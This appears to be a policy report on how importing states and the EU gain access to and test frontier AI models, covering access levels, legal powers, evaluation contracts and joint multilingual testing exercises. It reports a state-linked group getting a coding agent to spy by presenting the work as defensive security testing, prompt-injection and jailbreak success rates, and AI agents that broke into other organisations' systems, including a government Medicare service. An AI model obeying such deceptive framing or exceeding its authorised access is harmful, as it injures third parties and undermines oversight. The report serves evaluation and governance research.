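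*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that the White House had reversed its decision after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026), another Reuters story, also relies on the Telegraph and says that neither President Trump's representatives nor the two companies had immediately responded.

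The two newspaper reports were 17 days apart, but the interruption may have lasted longer. The date of the request is not public, and AISI had lacked access to Mythos 5.1 since its release, 40 days before the reported reversal. Butcher writes that the White House's instruction prompted Anthropic to hold the model back. That is plausible, but Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed.

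The September request seems to have had no legal force, yet Anthropic, at least, complied. RUSI had argued after the June order that a company the Pentagon had just labelled a supply-chain risk could not easily refuse a "voluntary" arrangement. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that the White House calls its approval of the companies' partner lists voluntary, while CNBC's sources say otherwise. An informal request is in some ways worse for an importing state than an order. The June directive had a date, a stated scope and a formal end, whereas British officials in September had no published text to challenge.

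### What each level of access lets a tester conclude

Even when a developer agrees to give testers access, the two sides may mean different things by it. RUSI points out that evaluators don't agree on how much access is enough, and that the EU's code of practice for developers calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. Testers can draw quite different conclusions from each of the main levels of access.

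| What the tester has | What the tester can find out | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the product treats ordinary users, and whether they can get past its filters | The model's full ability |
| Version without safeguards | What the model can do in the chosen tests | Why it behaves as it does, and whether it would do the same outside a test |
| Reasoning records | Whether the model wrote about being tested, or misread the task | What influenced the model but never appeared in the text |
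| Weights (the trained parameters) | What further training can bring out, and what happens inside the model as it works | Which training data and methods produced the behaviour |
| Information on training | What changed between versions, and whether test answers were in the training data | Whether the developer's records are complete |

A tester can learn a lot from an ordinary paid account. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's commercial coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. The operators got the agent to cooperate by presenting the work as defensive security testing. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the agent then carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. A government tester could have tried the same deception without asking for special access.

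Public accounts are much less useful for measuring ability. When Fable 5's filters stop a request, the system passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. A tester who missed the notice would score Opus 4.8's answer as Fable 5's. The filters also change. The one that Anthropic trained in June blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. Tests of Fable 5 on 10 June and 10 July would therefore have measured different systems.

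Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so comparing them shows what the second level adds. Tests of Fable 5 indicate how hard it is to get past the filters, and tests of Mythos 5 indicate what an attacker who succeeded could do. A ministry needs both results, because weak filters matter little if the model is harmless, and strong filters may make a dangerous model tolerable.

Reasoning records, the text a model writes as it works through a problem, help testers interpret a low score. A model may have failed because it lacked the skill or because it misunderstood the instructions, and the record will often show which. The record is weaker evidence of a model's motives because it can leave out things that affected the answer.

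Developers guard weights most closely, partly for commercial reasons and partly because every copy in a foreign ministry is another that someone could steal. According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that the companies' own security would not stop an adversary country from taking the models. Importing states are therefore unlikely to get the weights of closed models soon. The disagreement between AISI and Anthropic over Mythos 5's successors shows how much can depend on the last level, information about training.

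A foreign government might ask to place an examiner at a developer, but Washington could cut off that access too. The June order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so a British or Kenyan examiner working there would also have lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### Testing open-weight models

A developer cannot withdraw a model that already runs on the tester's own machines, so open-weight models are the obvious place for an importing state to start. Many states also have a practical reason to test them. RUSI notes that Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and that Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them.

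The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 shows how quickly testers can work. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026, and AISI and its American counterpart published their results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. Besides scoring Kimi K3 on the browser flaws and the simulated network, the institutes found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Moonshot warned that the model might make unexpected decisions when instructions were ambiguous, and advised users to set explicit limits.

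An importing state with suitable tests could have produced those results alone. But much of their meaning came from a comparison with the strongest closed models, which the state could not have made because only the developers could provide those models with their safeguards disabled. A state working alone must therefore rely on others to learn how far an open model is behind the frontier.

AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Kimi K3's results fit a lag of about that size. It averaged 17 steps in July, still below the 22 that the first version of Claude Mythos Preview, announced in early April, had reached on the same network. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking task the best models can manage doubles every 4.7 months. If that pace holds, a model four months behind the leader can handle tasks about 55% as long, and a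 model seven months behind can handle tasks about 36% as long.

How much the lag matters depends on what the state wants to know. If a ministry is worried about criminals, an open model is well worth testing, because criminals can download it too and nobody can cut off their access. The lag also gives some warning, since within about half a year, an attacker with an open model may be able to do what a closed model can do today. But if the ministry has built its own services on Claude or ChatGPT, testing Kimi K3 will reveal very little about how those products fail. It also can't reveal a danger that has so far appeared only in the newest closed models.

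Hardware is a more ordinary obstacle. Even in compressed form, Kimi K3's parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill eighteen graphics cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and running the model requires more memory still. A small institute could rent such machines for a few weeks at a time or start with a smaller model. But renting from an American cloud company brings back some of the dependence that open weights were supposed to remove, because the company or its government can refuse service. A state that expects to test regularly has a fair case for owning at least one set of machines that can run a large model.

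The supply of new open models could also stop. Moonshot might keep its next model closed, or a government might forbid its release. Woodward and Rogoyski judge open models to be both more capable and more politically exposed than people commonly assume. In August, TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reported that the review process the American administration was finalising would cover only closed models. After a ban, a state's testers could still practise on copies it had already downloaded, but those copies would soon stop representing the threat. At AISI's estimated pace, the length of the hacking tasks that the best models can manage grows nearly sixfold in a year.

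## The EU AI Office: a legal power to evaluate, and hired evaluators

Britain's testers can examine a closed American model only while its developer and Washington agree, but the European Union has given itself a legal right to examine such models. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses. The Commission does this work through its AI Office, launched the same year. The EU is not a state, but it faces the same problem as states that import frontier AI. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, places it a distant third in AI behind the United States and China.

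Britain began by hiring testers, whereas the EU first wrote the legal powers to evaluate AI and then looked for people who could use them, many of whom were outside contractors.

### What the AI Act allows

The Act covers all general-purpose models on the EU market and puts extra duties on those with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. Under Article 91 the Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of the member states. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office may do this when the information it has gathered is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or when it is investigating a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from its scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts to do the testing.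 It can also ask for access through the interface that software developers use, or by other technical means, including source code.

In July 2026 the European Commission added the practical details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission can demand access to the model's weights, the machines that host it, and everything the developer's own employees can reach, as well as the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. It can set a deadline and a minimum speed, so a developer can't comply by offering a connection too slow to use. It can also make the developer switch off any logging of the tests, which stops the developer from reading the questions and training its next model on the answers.

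On paper, this goes well beyond what AISI gets by agreement. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began exactly a year later. In between, the EU amended the Act through the AI Omnibus. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission's consolidated text of the Act marks no change to Article 92.

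### External testing under the Code of Practice

Most large developers have also signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that gives them one way to show they comply with the Act. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an article from autumn 2025, reported 27 signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

For models with systemic risk, the Code asks developers to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to their own tests. A developer may skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer searched early enough and found nobody qualified. After release, the developer should give some outside evaluators free access to the model, its reasoning records, and the version with the fewest safeguards.

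The exception for failed searches could matter a lot. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the AI Office's unit for the riskiest models as small and the pool of qualified independent evaluators as "thinner still". The fewer evaluators there are, the more often a developer can truthfully report that it found none. The developer also chooses the evaluator, so the Commission still needs a way to check the results it receives.

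### Staff and pay

In June 2026 a member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its own rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, answered that the Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, and that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The unit is less than half the size of AISI's technical staff. The previous autumn, the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of the year, so it seems to have fallen well short of its target. On 31 July, two days before enforcement began, the Commission announced another 38 people to monitor AI companies.

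The safety unit attracted some strong recruits early on. Jan Brauner came from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. But at least two members of the Office moved to AISI in 2025.

Pay is one likely reason. Transformer found that the Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while AISI pays its engineers up to about $195,000 and leading companies pay many times more. Low taxes on EU salaries narrow the gap with AISI but probably don't close it. AISI also hires foreigners, while the Office hires only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Applications to the Office take several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait.

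Senior posts were especially hard to fill. Applications for lead scientific adviser, the person who would guide model testing, closed in December 2024. The Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, at the end of July 2026, about nineteen months later. In that time, the best models' abilities on hacking tasks had more than quadrupled by AISI's measure, even at the slower of its two estimated rates. The safety unit also had no permanent head in the autumn of 2025.

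The Office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which first met shortly before enforcement began. The Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model without a further competition. This is a quick way to get expertise, but the panel is not a test team because its members are advisers with other jobs.

### The evaluation contracts

In 2025 the Office invited bids for help with testing. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* reports that the money came from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for technology, and that bids were due on 25 August. The Commission divided the work into six contracts, or lots:

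- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (€1.8 million)
- cyberattacks (€2 million)
- loss of control over AI
- harmful manipulation
- risks to society more broadly, such as damage to democratic processes
- software and cloud support for testing AI agents

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, lists similar tasks for each of the first five. Contractors hold workshops with the Office to describe how the harm could occur and set thresholds for concern. They build new tests that stay private to the Commission, adapt public ones and write a standard procedure for reporting results. On request, they also carry out red-teaming and "uplift studies", which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help.

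A consortium led by FAR.AI, a research non-profit based in California, won the first lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) names SecureBio and SaferAI as partners and three more organisations as subcontractors. The contract runs for three years. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot.

These contracts are small. €1.8 million over three years is €600,000 a year shared among six organisations, so each would receive, on average, less than the salary of one engineer at the top of AISI's scale. If all six lots run for three years, they will cost about €3 million a year in total, or 4% of AISI's budget. That is enough for good test sets and occasional studies, but probably not for thorough testing of every major release.

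Governments are also buying from the same few suppliers. SecureBio (2026) describes its EU work as its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain hired SaferAI in October 2025, for about £64,000, to review how AISI assesses risk (the UK government's *Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies*). Sharing suppliers saves effort and makes results easier to compare, but it can also spread the same mistake to several governments, which might then take each other's agreement as confirmation.

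The EU's independence rules could shrink the pool of experts further. When the Commission appoints an expert for a formal evaluation, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous twelve months. It doesn't have to reject experts who have had such contracts. But people often learn to test frontier models by working for the companies that make them, so a strict reading would exclude some of the best candidates.

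### Five months to reach Mythos

When AISI published its results on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the AI Office had no access to the model. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the Office's head, Lucilla Sioli, confirmed that spring that talks with Anthropic had not secured access. She also said the Office's analysis had found significant capabilities in Mythos. That analysis presumably relied on what others had published.

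OpenAI offered the Commission access to its model sooner. Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI's intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that the Commission welcomed the offer on 11 May, but its spokesman could not yet say which EU body would receive the model. That month, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen to ask that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, be given access to Mythos.

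Anthropic offered ENISA access to an advanced AI security model after meeting the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* notes that the EU first had to set up a secure way to handle the model. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that Anthropic released Fable 5 shortly after the EU reached its agreement in early June, and that Washington issued the export order within days of the release.

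On 10 September a Commission spokesman confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)). The confirmation came five months after the first Mythos announcement and three months after selected partners had received Mythos 5. ENISA already had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, obtained within about a week of its release. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission had disclosed which configuration ENISA was testing (The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*), so a low score would be hard to interpret. ENISA did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine.

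In its announcement, the Commission mentioned access only for ENISA, which helps protect European networks, and not for the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act. It attributed the access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic and did not mention Article 92. The EU therefore got the model much as Britain had, through negotiation, but later.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties.

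The Office then turned to the summer's accidents, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the two companies volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests covering security, external evaluation and monitoring. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents.

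By late November the Commission had followed up to ask how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do | Known use by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Several rounds of requests |
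| 92 | Evaluate a model, or appoint experts to do so | None public |
| 93 | Ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model | None public |
| 101 | Fine a developer | None public |

Four months is not long for a new regulator, and written questions are a sensible place to start, but the answers are the developer's own account. Uuk describes an open letter in which three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers ask the Commission to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines. They argue that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs to be able to verify those declarations.

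### Does legal power bring access?

ENISA received Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra within six weeks of the start of enforcement, but that timing does not by itself prove that the law worked, because OpenAI and Anthropic had made their first offers in May and June, before the Commission could compel them. The companies knew the date was coming, so the law may still have influenced them, but the Commission has not said whether it did.

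Britain's experience weakens the case, because AISI got Mythos Preview months earlier with no legal power. This is probably because AISI's tests were useful to Anthropic. Companies fix the faults that AISI's red team finds, and they had less to gain from a body that was still working out how to store the model safely. Skilled evaluators can get access without legal power, at least while a developer is willing.

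Legal power should matter more when a developer is unwilling, and Mythos 5.1, which at first went only to American partners, would have been a good test. The Act covers models that a company places on the EU market, so Anthropic could have argued that Mythos 5.1 fell outside it. An American export order would be harder to overcome, because the Commission can fine a company for withholding a model but can't exempt it from American law. If the Commission demanded access and the American government forbade it, Anthropic would have to break one law or withdraw from the EU.

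### Can the skill be bought?

The Office can clearly get some of the expertise it needs through contracts. The Commission took about five months from the bidding deadline to name a contractor for biological and chemical risks, far less time than it needed to appoint one adviser. Contracts also avoid the citizenship rule and the EU's pay scales. Through FAR.AI and its partners, the Office can use American and British specialists it could not have hired as staff.

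The tender is some evidence that the EU, at least, can specify a test, although the usual objection is that a buyer without its own experts can't specify one or judge the result. The Office asked for private tests, uplift studies and updates on elicitation, and set aside a separate lot for agents. Whoever wrote the tender understood the field fairly well. But the Office already had a safety unit with experienced researchers, so the tender doesn't show that a ministry without such people could have written it.

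Judging the results will be harder, and the Office's record doesn't yet show whether it can. The same contractor may help define a danger, build the test, run it and write the template for reporting the results. If that contractor fails to draw out a model's full capabilities, the score will be too low, and every later step will rely on it. Someone at the Office has to be able to rerun a few of the tests and notice the error. In Cohen and Levinthal's terms, the contracts give the Office access to more outside knowledge, but its own staff determine how much it can absorb.

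Tests also become outdated. AISI found in 2026 that the best models had become too capable for tasks that were still useful a few months before. The contract with FAR.AI's consortium lasts until about early 2029, and the Office will need people who can tell when a test it paid for in the first year no longer measures anything. The safety unit has some 40 people to cover five kinds of risk, or about eight for each, including those who manage contracts or write to developers.

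A smaller importing state could copy the EU's tender more easily than its law. Many governments could afford €9 million, but the threat of a fine depends on developers wanting to stay in the state's market. The state would still need a few testers of its own before inviting bids. It could also require contractors to hand over their code and run the first evaluations alongside its staff, who would learn some of what a written report leaves out.

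## Singapore, Australia and the joint tests of national institutes

Governments can also learn to test models by testing them together. Since 2024 a network of safety institutes and similar offices has run three joint exercises and published accounts of where members' results disagreed. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 they changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and Britain became its coordinator, as the UK Government announced. Singapore has helped lead all three exercises, and Australia took part before it had an institute of its own.

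### What Singapore built

Singapore's institute is based at the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, and works with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency that oversees the country's digital economy. No separate figure for the institute's staff or budget appears to be public. However, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) list everyone who worked on the second and third exercises, apparently grouped by country. Each list seems to include twelve people from Singapore, nine of whom are on both. That would be a small but fairly stable team, about an eighth of the size of AISI's technical staff.

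Singapore had been building testing tools for some time. IMDA first developed AI Verify, a toolkit for checking conventional AI systems such as image classifiers. Project Moonshot followed for language models. This open-source software sends a model many test questions, then records and scores the answers.

Singapore also recruits testers from across the region. In November and December 2024, IMDA and Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit, ran an Asia-Pacific red-teaming exercise. More than 350 participants from nine countries tried to get four language models to produce biased stereotypes, in English and regional languages, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* argues that no single party could test across so many languages and cultures.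 For the 2026 challenge, IMDA switched from testing models to testing the applications built on them, and focused on leaks of personal data. Its partners included institutes in Brunei, Cambodia, China, India and Indonesia (IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026)).

Companies also submit their own products for testing. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) describes how the technology arm of Kasikornbank, a large Thai bank, entered a chatbot in Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox. The chatbot only had to explain staff benefits, and its developers expected a routine check, but the testers attacked it in several languages and scripts.

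Singapore can run large automated tests alone, since it ran the second exercise in all ten languages. It needs partners to translate the questions and judge the answers. Canada's institute handled Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, for example, and Kenya's handled Kiswahili. Australia took on Mandarin, one of Singapore's official languages, so Singapore may be short of staff time as well as language skills. Britain led the hacking tests. None of the exercises required an unreleased model or a closed one with its safeguards off, so they do not show whether Singapore could get either.

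### The three exercises

| Exercise | Led by | Models | What the members tested | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | Maths, reading and performance in 14 languages | Three public benchmarks |
| Languages, to February 2025 | Singapore, Japan | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Responses to harmful requests in ten languages | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts |
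| Hacking, to February 2025 | UK | Mistral Large | Hacking tasks and questions | 800 and 130,000 runs |
| Fraud and data leaks, to July 2025 | Singapore | One closed, one open-weight | AI agents in nine languages | 156 tasks per language |
| Hacking by agents, to July 2025 | UK | Two open-weight | Two public sets of hacking tasks | 119 tasks, ten attempts each in the main runs |

The members wanted to compare testing methods more than to judge models. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* acknowledges that the tests they chose for the pilot were probably too easy for good models. The later exercises produced some findings about safety, but mostly from a single run per language.

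In the language exercise, human reviewers judged 85 per cent of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 74 per cent of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English. They were best at resisting requests to violate intellectual property and worst at resisting jailbreaks. Japan's institute found that prompt injections, which try to override a model's instructions, succeeded against one model 64 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26 per cent in English. But the two models handled privacy worse in English than in some other languages.

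Agents did worse, with the closed model passing 46 per cent of its tasks on average and the open-weight one 23 per cent. To pass a task, an agent had to, for example, refuse to find a fake passport or ignore a malicious instruction hidden in a file. Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the tests in the hacking strand, and Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse them. The two models succeeded in roughly 57 to 68 per cent of attempts at Intercode and 8 to 11 per cent at Cybench, which is harder.

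### Why the same model got different scores

In the pilot, three institutes gave Llama the same test of primary-school maths, GSM8K. All three showed it eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Llama scored 96.4 per cent in the American institute's test, 94.8 in the British one's and 89.9 in Singapore's. The published margins of error were about half a point, so the differences were not due to chance.

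The teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to limits on answer length and to how the software extracted the final number from the text. Either setting can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong, for instance if the model reaches the length limit before it states the result. After the repair, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent. The full test has 1,319 questions, so about 83 more answers were marked correct, although the model had not changed. If Singapore had worked alone, it might well have published the lower score, because it looked reasonable.

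Another gap in the pilot came from differences in prompting rather than a mistake. On a reading test with some unanswerable questions, the American institute scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3. The Americans asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining their instructions. Singapore gave basic instructions with four examples, and Britain gave only basic instructions. The highest score is the best guide to what the model can do, while the lower ones may be closer to what a casual user would get. A ministry that compared the American score for one model with the British score for another could easily rank them in the wrong order.

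Reading thousands of answers takes a long time, so the members had another language model grade them and then checked its grades. In the language exercise, its grades differed from those of human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of Japanese answers and 15 per cent of Telugu ones. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful help.

In Japan's figures, human reviewers found 111 unacceptable answers among 800 from the two models to one set of prompts. The grader caught only 52 of them. It raised no false alarms, but a government that relied on it would have missed more than half of the unacceptable answers. The reviewers could see the grader's verdicts as they worked, which may have drawn them towards agreement and made the grader look more accurate than it was. In the agent exercise, the members hid the verdicts from reviewers and used two graders, which disagreed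 with people on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the grader and language.

Translation sometimes changed what a prompt tested. One prompt asked for the Spanish translation of the English word "Hello". The Malay version changed "Hello" to "Helo", and the model refused because "Helo" is not English. In another prompt, the translators rendered "forge", as in forging handwriting, with a Malay word that means only "copy", so the request sounded innocent. Differences in national law also affected some prompts. The reviewers of the Cantonese answers worked in Canada, where the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poems had expired, so a request meant to test respect for copyright was legal there.

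Scoring in the joint tests was inconsistent. One prompt asked how a rogue agent might disable copyright enforcement. The model gave similar lists of methods in English and French, but only the French reviewer considered the list detailed enough to act on. A South Korean reviewer changed their mind when they saw the same answers again. In the agent exercise, members could not agree in advance whether it was safe to send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. The Canadian and French chapters of Seah and colleagues' report give different English pass rates for the same model, 57 and 60 per cent, without explaining the difference.

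Faults in the tests caused some of the agents' failures. The instructions for one hacking task told the agent to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", and this error caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, both agents failed all ten times, at least sometimes because the test machine could not reach a file that opened in an ordinary browser. A keyword search suggested that faults of this kind appeared in 40 per cent of one model's failures and 13 per cent of the other's. A better model could have worked around many of them, but the scores probably understate what these models could do.

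The results were sometimes harder to interpret than to score. Both agents seemed better at resisting hidden malicious instructions in Farsi than in English. The pass rates alone could not show why, but Canada's reviewers read the records and concluded that the agents were worse at carrying out instructions in Farsi. They expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable in it, which was a reason to test again.

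The official write-up contradicts itself on how temperature, the setting that controls randomness, affected two models. Seah and colleagues' detailed analysis shows that the model they call E did worse when the testers raised the temperature, while model F was largely unaffected. Their summary of best practices swaps the two, so an institute that relied only on the summary would adjust the wrong model.

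### What the members have written down

In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers many of the mistakes above. It recommends that testers keep full records, begin with small runs, read failed attempts and compare an automated grader with human judgement on a sample. It also recommends dividing the questions into a handful for exploring, 70 to 80 per cent for refining the prompts and 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. A tester who refines prompts on the final-score questions will overstate how well the model does on new ones.

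This advice is sound but takes judgement to follow. If a tester divided Cybench's 40 tasks this way, only 8 to 12 would remain for the final score, too few for a precise result. The guide calls its percentages a rule of thumb and leaves the choice to the tester. It also tells testers to compare early results with developers' published scores, in case they have rented a faulty copy of the model. That would catch some errors, but it could also make testers look harder for mistakes when their score differs from the developer's than when it matches.

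The guide does not cover how to build a test, how to interpret the results, red-teaming, AI agents or studies of whether a model helps people do dangerous things. It therefore omits much of what the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does. The members wrote it for current and prospective third-party evaluators, and they chose automated tests partly because newcomers will probably start with them. Some of the other subjects may follow. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will concentrate on agents next. Members have also published their own advice. France's institute, for example, recommends that testers with little money first ask which decision a test would inform and what result would change it.

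People seem to have learned things from the joint exercises that the guide cannot fully convey, as the idea of tacit knowledge would predict. Under the guide, testers should begin with small runs and read the records for unexpected model behaviour. Singapore's team found the error in its own settings by going through the records with colleagues who had got a different number.

### Britain's software and Australia's new institute

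AISI passes on much of its skill through Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. In the pilot, the institutes used both Inspect and Moonshot. For the hacking tests that followed, they agreed from the start to use Inspect and a common set of prompts. This saved time and made records easier to compare, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). AISI also showed its new Engineering Playbook at the Seoul meeting. The network's guide refers readers to AISI's elicitation protocol and to a paper by AISI and its American counterpart on analysing test records.

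Some of the help comes from countries other than Britain. The guide relies most heavily on an American document, NIST AI 800-2, and refers three times to IMDA's advice on testing applications. France supplied a hacking benchmark for the second exercise.

Australia has received much of this help. In the language exercise, it reran the Mandarin tests with researchers from Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO. Within five months it was one of three members running hacking agents in Inspect. The contributor lists suggest that its group grew from seven people to fourteen between the two exercises, and that five of the original seven stayed on. Most of this happened before the government announced an institute.

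Australia announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2025 and planned to open it in early 2026 (HSF Kramer's *Australia to establish AI Safety Institute* (2025)). Failure First, a website on AI safety, gives the initial budget as A$29.9 million. That is about £15 million, less than a quarter of what AISI receives in a year. *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an opinion piece in Pearls and Irritations, called for up to A$100 million a year.

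On 25 May 2026, Australian and UK ministers agreed in Canberra that their institutes would share what they learn and do joint research. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia and UK strengthen partnership* described the Australian institute as "currently being established". The agreement also makes staff exchanges possible, according to the UK Government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*. An exchange could help Australia more than another manual would. An Australian engineer who spent six months at AISI would see how testers decide that a low score is suspicious, and would bring that experience home. The new institute would have to manage without that engineer in the meantime, which would be hard for a small team.

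Australia may soon need officials who can judge the quality of frontier AI evaluations. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government service that reports Medicare statistics. The government responded in November with plans for an AI safety regulator and new duties for frontier developers, including third-party evaluation (White, *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*).

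### Whether shared tools spread skill

A state that builds its testing on British software could end up relying on Britain instead of a company in California. This is not much of a worry for the software itself, because Inspect is open-source. A copy would keep working if relations with Britain soured, and anyone with good engineers can read and repair it. Similarly, testers in the agent exercise still used the United States' version of Cybench, although the United States, which helped lead the pilot, is not among the listed participants.

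It is harder for a state to stop depending on other people's tests. Public benchmarks go out of date, and AISI shares some of its best work only with chosen partners. A state that can run tests but not write them has to wait for others to release new ones. Most of the tasks in the fraud exercise came from existing public benchmarks, and the members had to adapt or rewrite many of them because few suitable tests existed.

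Shared software, like shared suppliers, can spread a mistake. Singapore found its error in the pilot because the institutes had set up their tests separately and got different answers, but the misnamed file would have misled every institute that ran that task. The network could keep most of the savings from shared software and some of the protection against shared mistakes if one or two members wrote their own version of a small part of each test.

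There is reasonable evidence that the exercises spread skill as well as software, since Singapore and France both progressed from following a protocol to improving it. After the pilot, Singapore designed the method for the language exercise and led the work on fraud and data leaks. It then worked with a partner on a new, more realistic test of data leaks to follow up gaps that the agent exercise had exposed (Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*). France noticed that the instructions required the automated grader to work out something the testers already knew, and wrote a simpler version.

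The evidence for Australia is weaker, because it shows that Australians ran the hacking tests but not how much they could have done without British help. A simple way for their new institute to find out would be to give its staff the records of a test with a known fault, such as the misnamed file, and see whether they notice the fault before reporting the score.

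## India and Kenya: institutes with small budgets and few specialists

Kenya joined the same network as Singapore and Australia at the network's first meeting, and India has announced a safety institute outside it. Neither country trains frontier models, but both use them. India accounts for 16 per cent of visits to ChatGPT, second only to the United States, according to Dias's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a February 2026 policy brief from the Partnership on AI, an American non-profit. Much of what the two governments have said about testing describes plans rather than finished work.

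### India's network of universities

India's government announced its institute at the end of January 2025. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a "hub and spoke" model, in which universities, research institutes and companies join a hub inside the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme, by taking on safety projects. Unlike AISI, which employs its testers, the Indian model lets specialists stay in their university posts, so the government doesn't have to compete with AI companies for full-time staff. But a professor with a three-year grant has no duty to set other work aside and test a new model when it appears.

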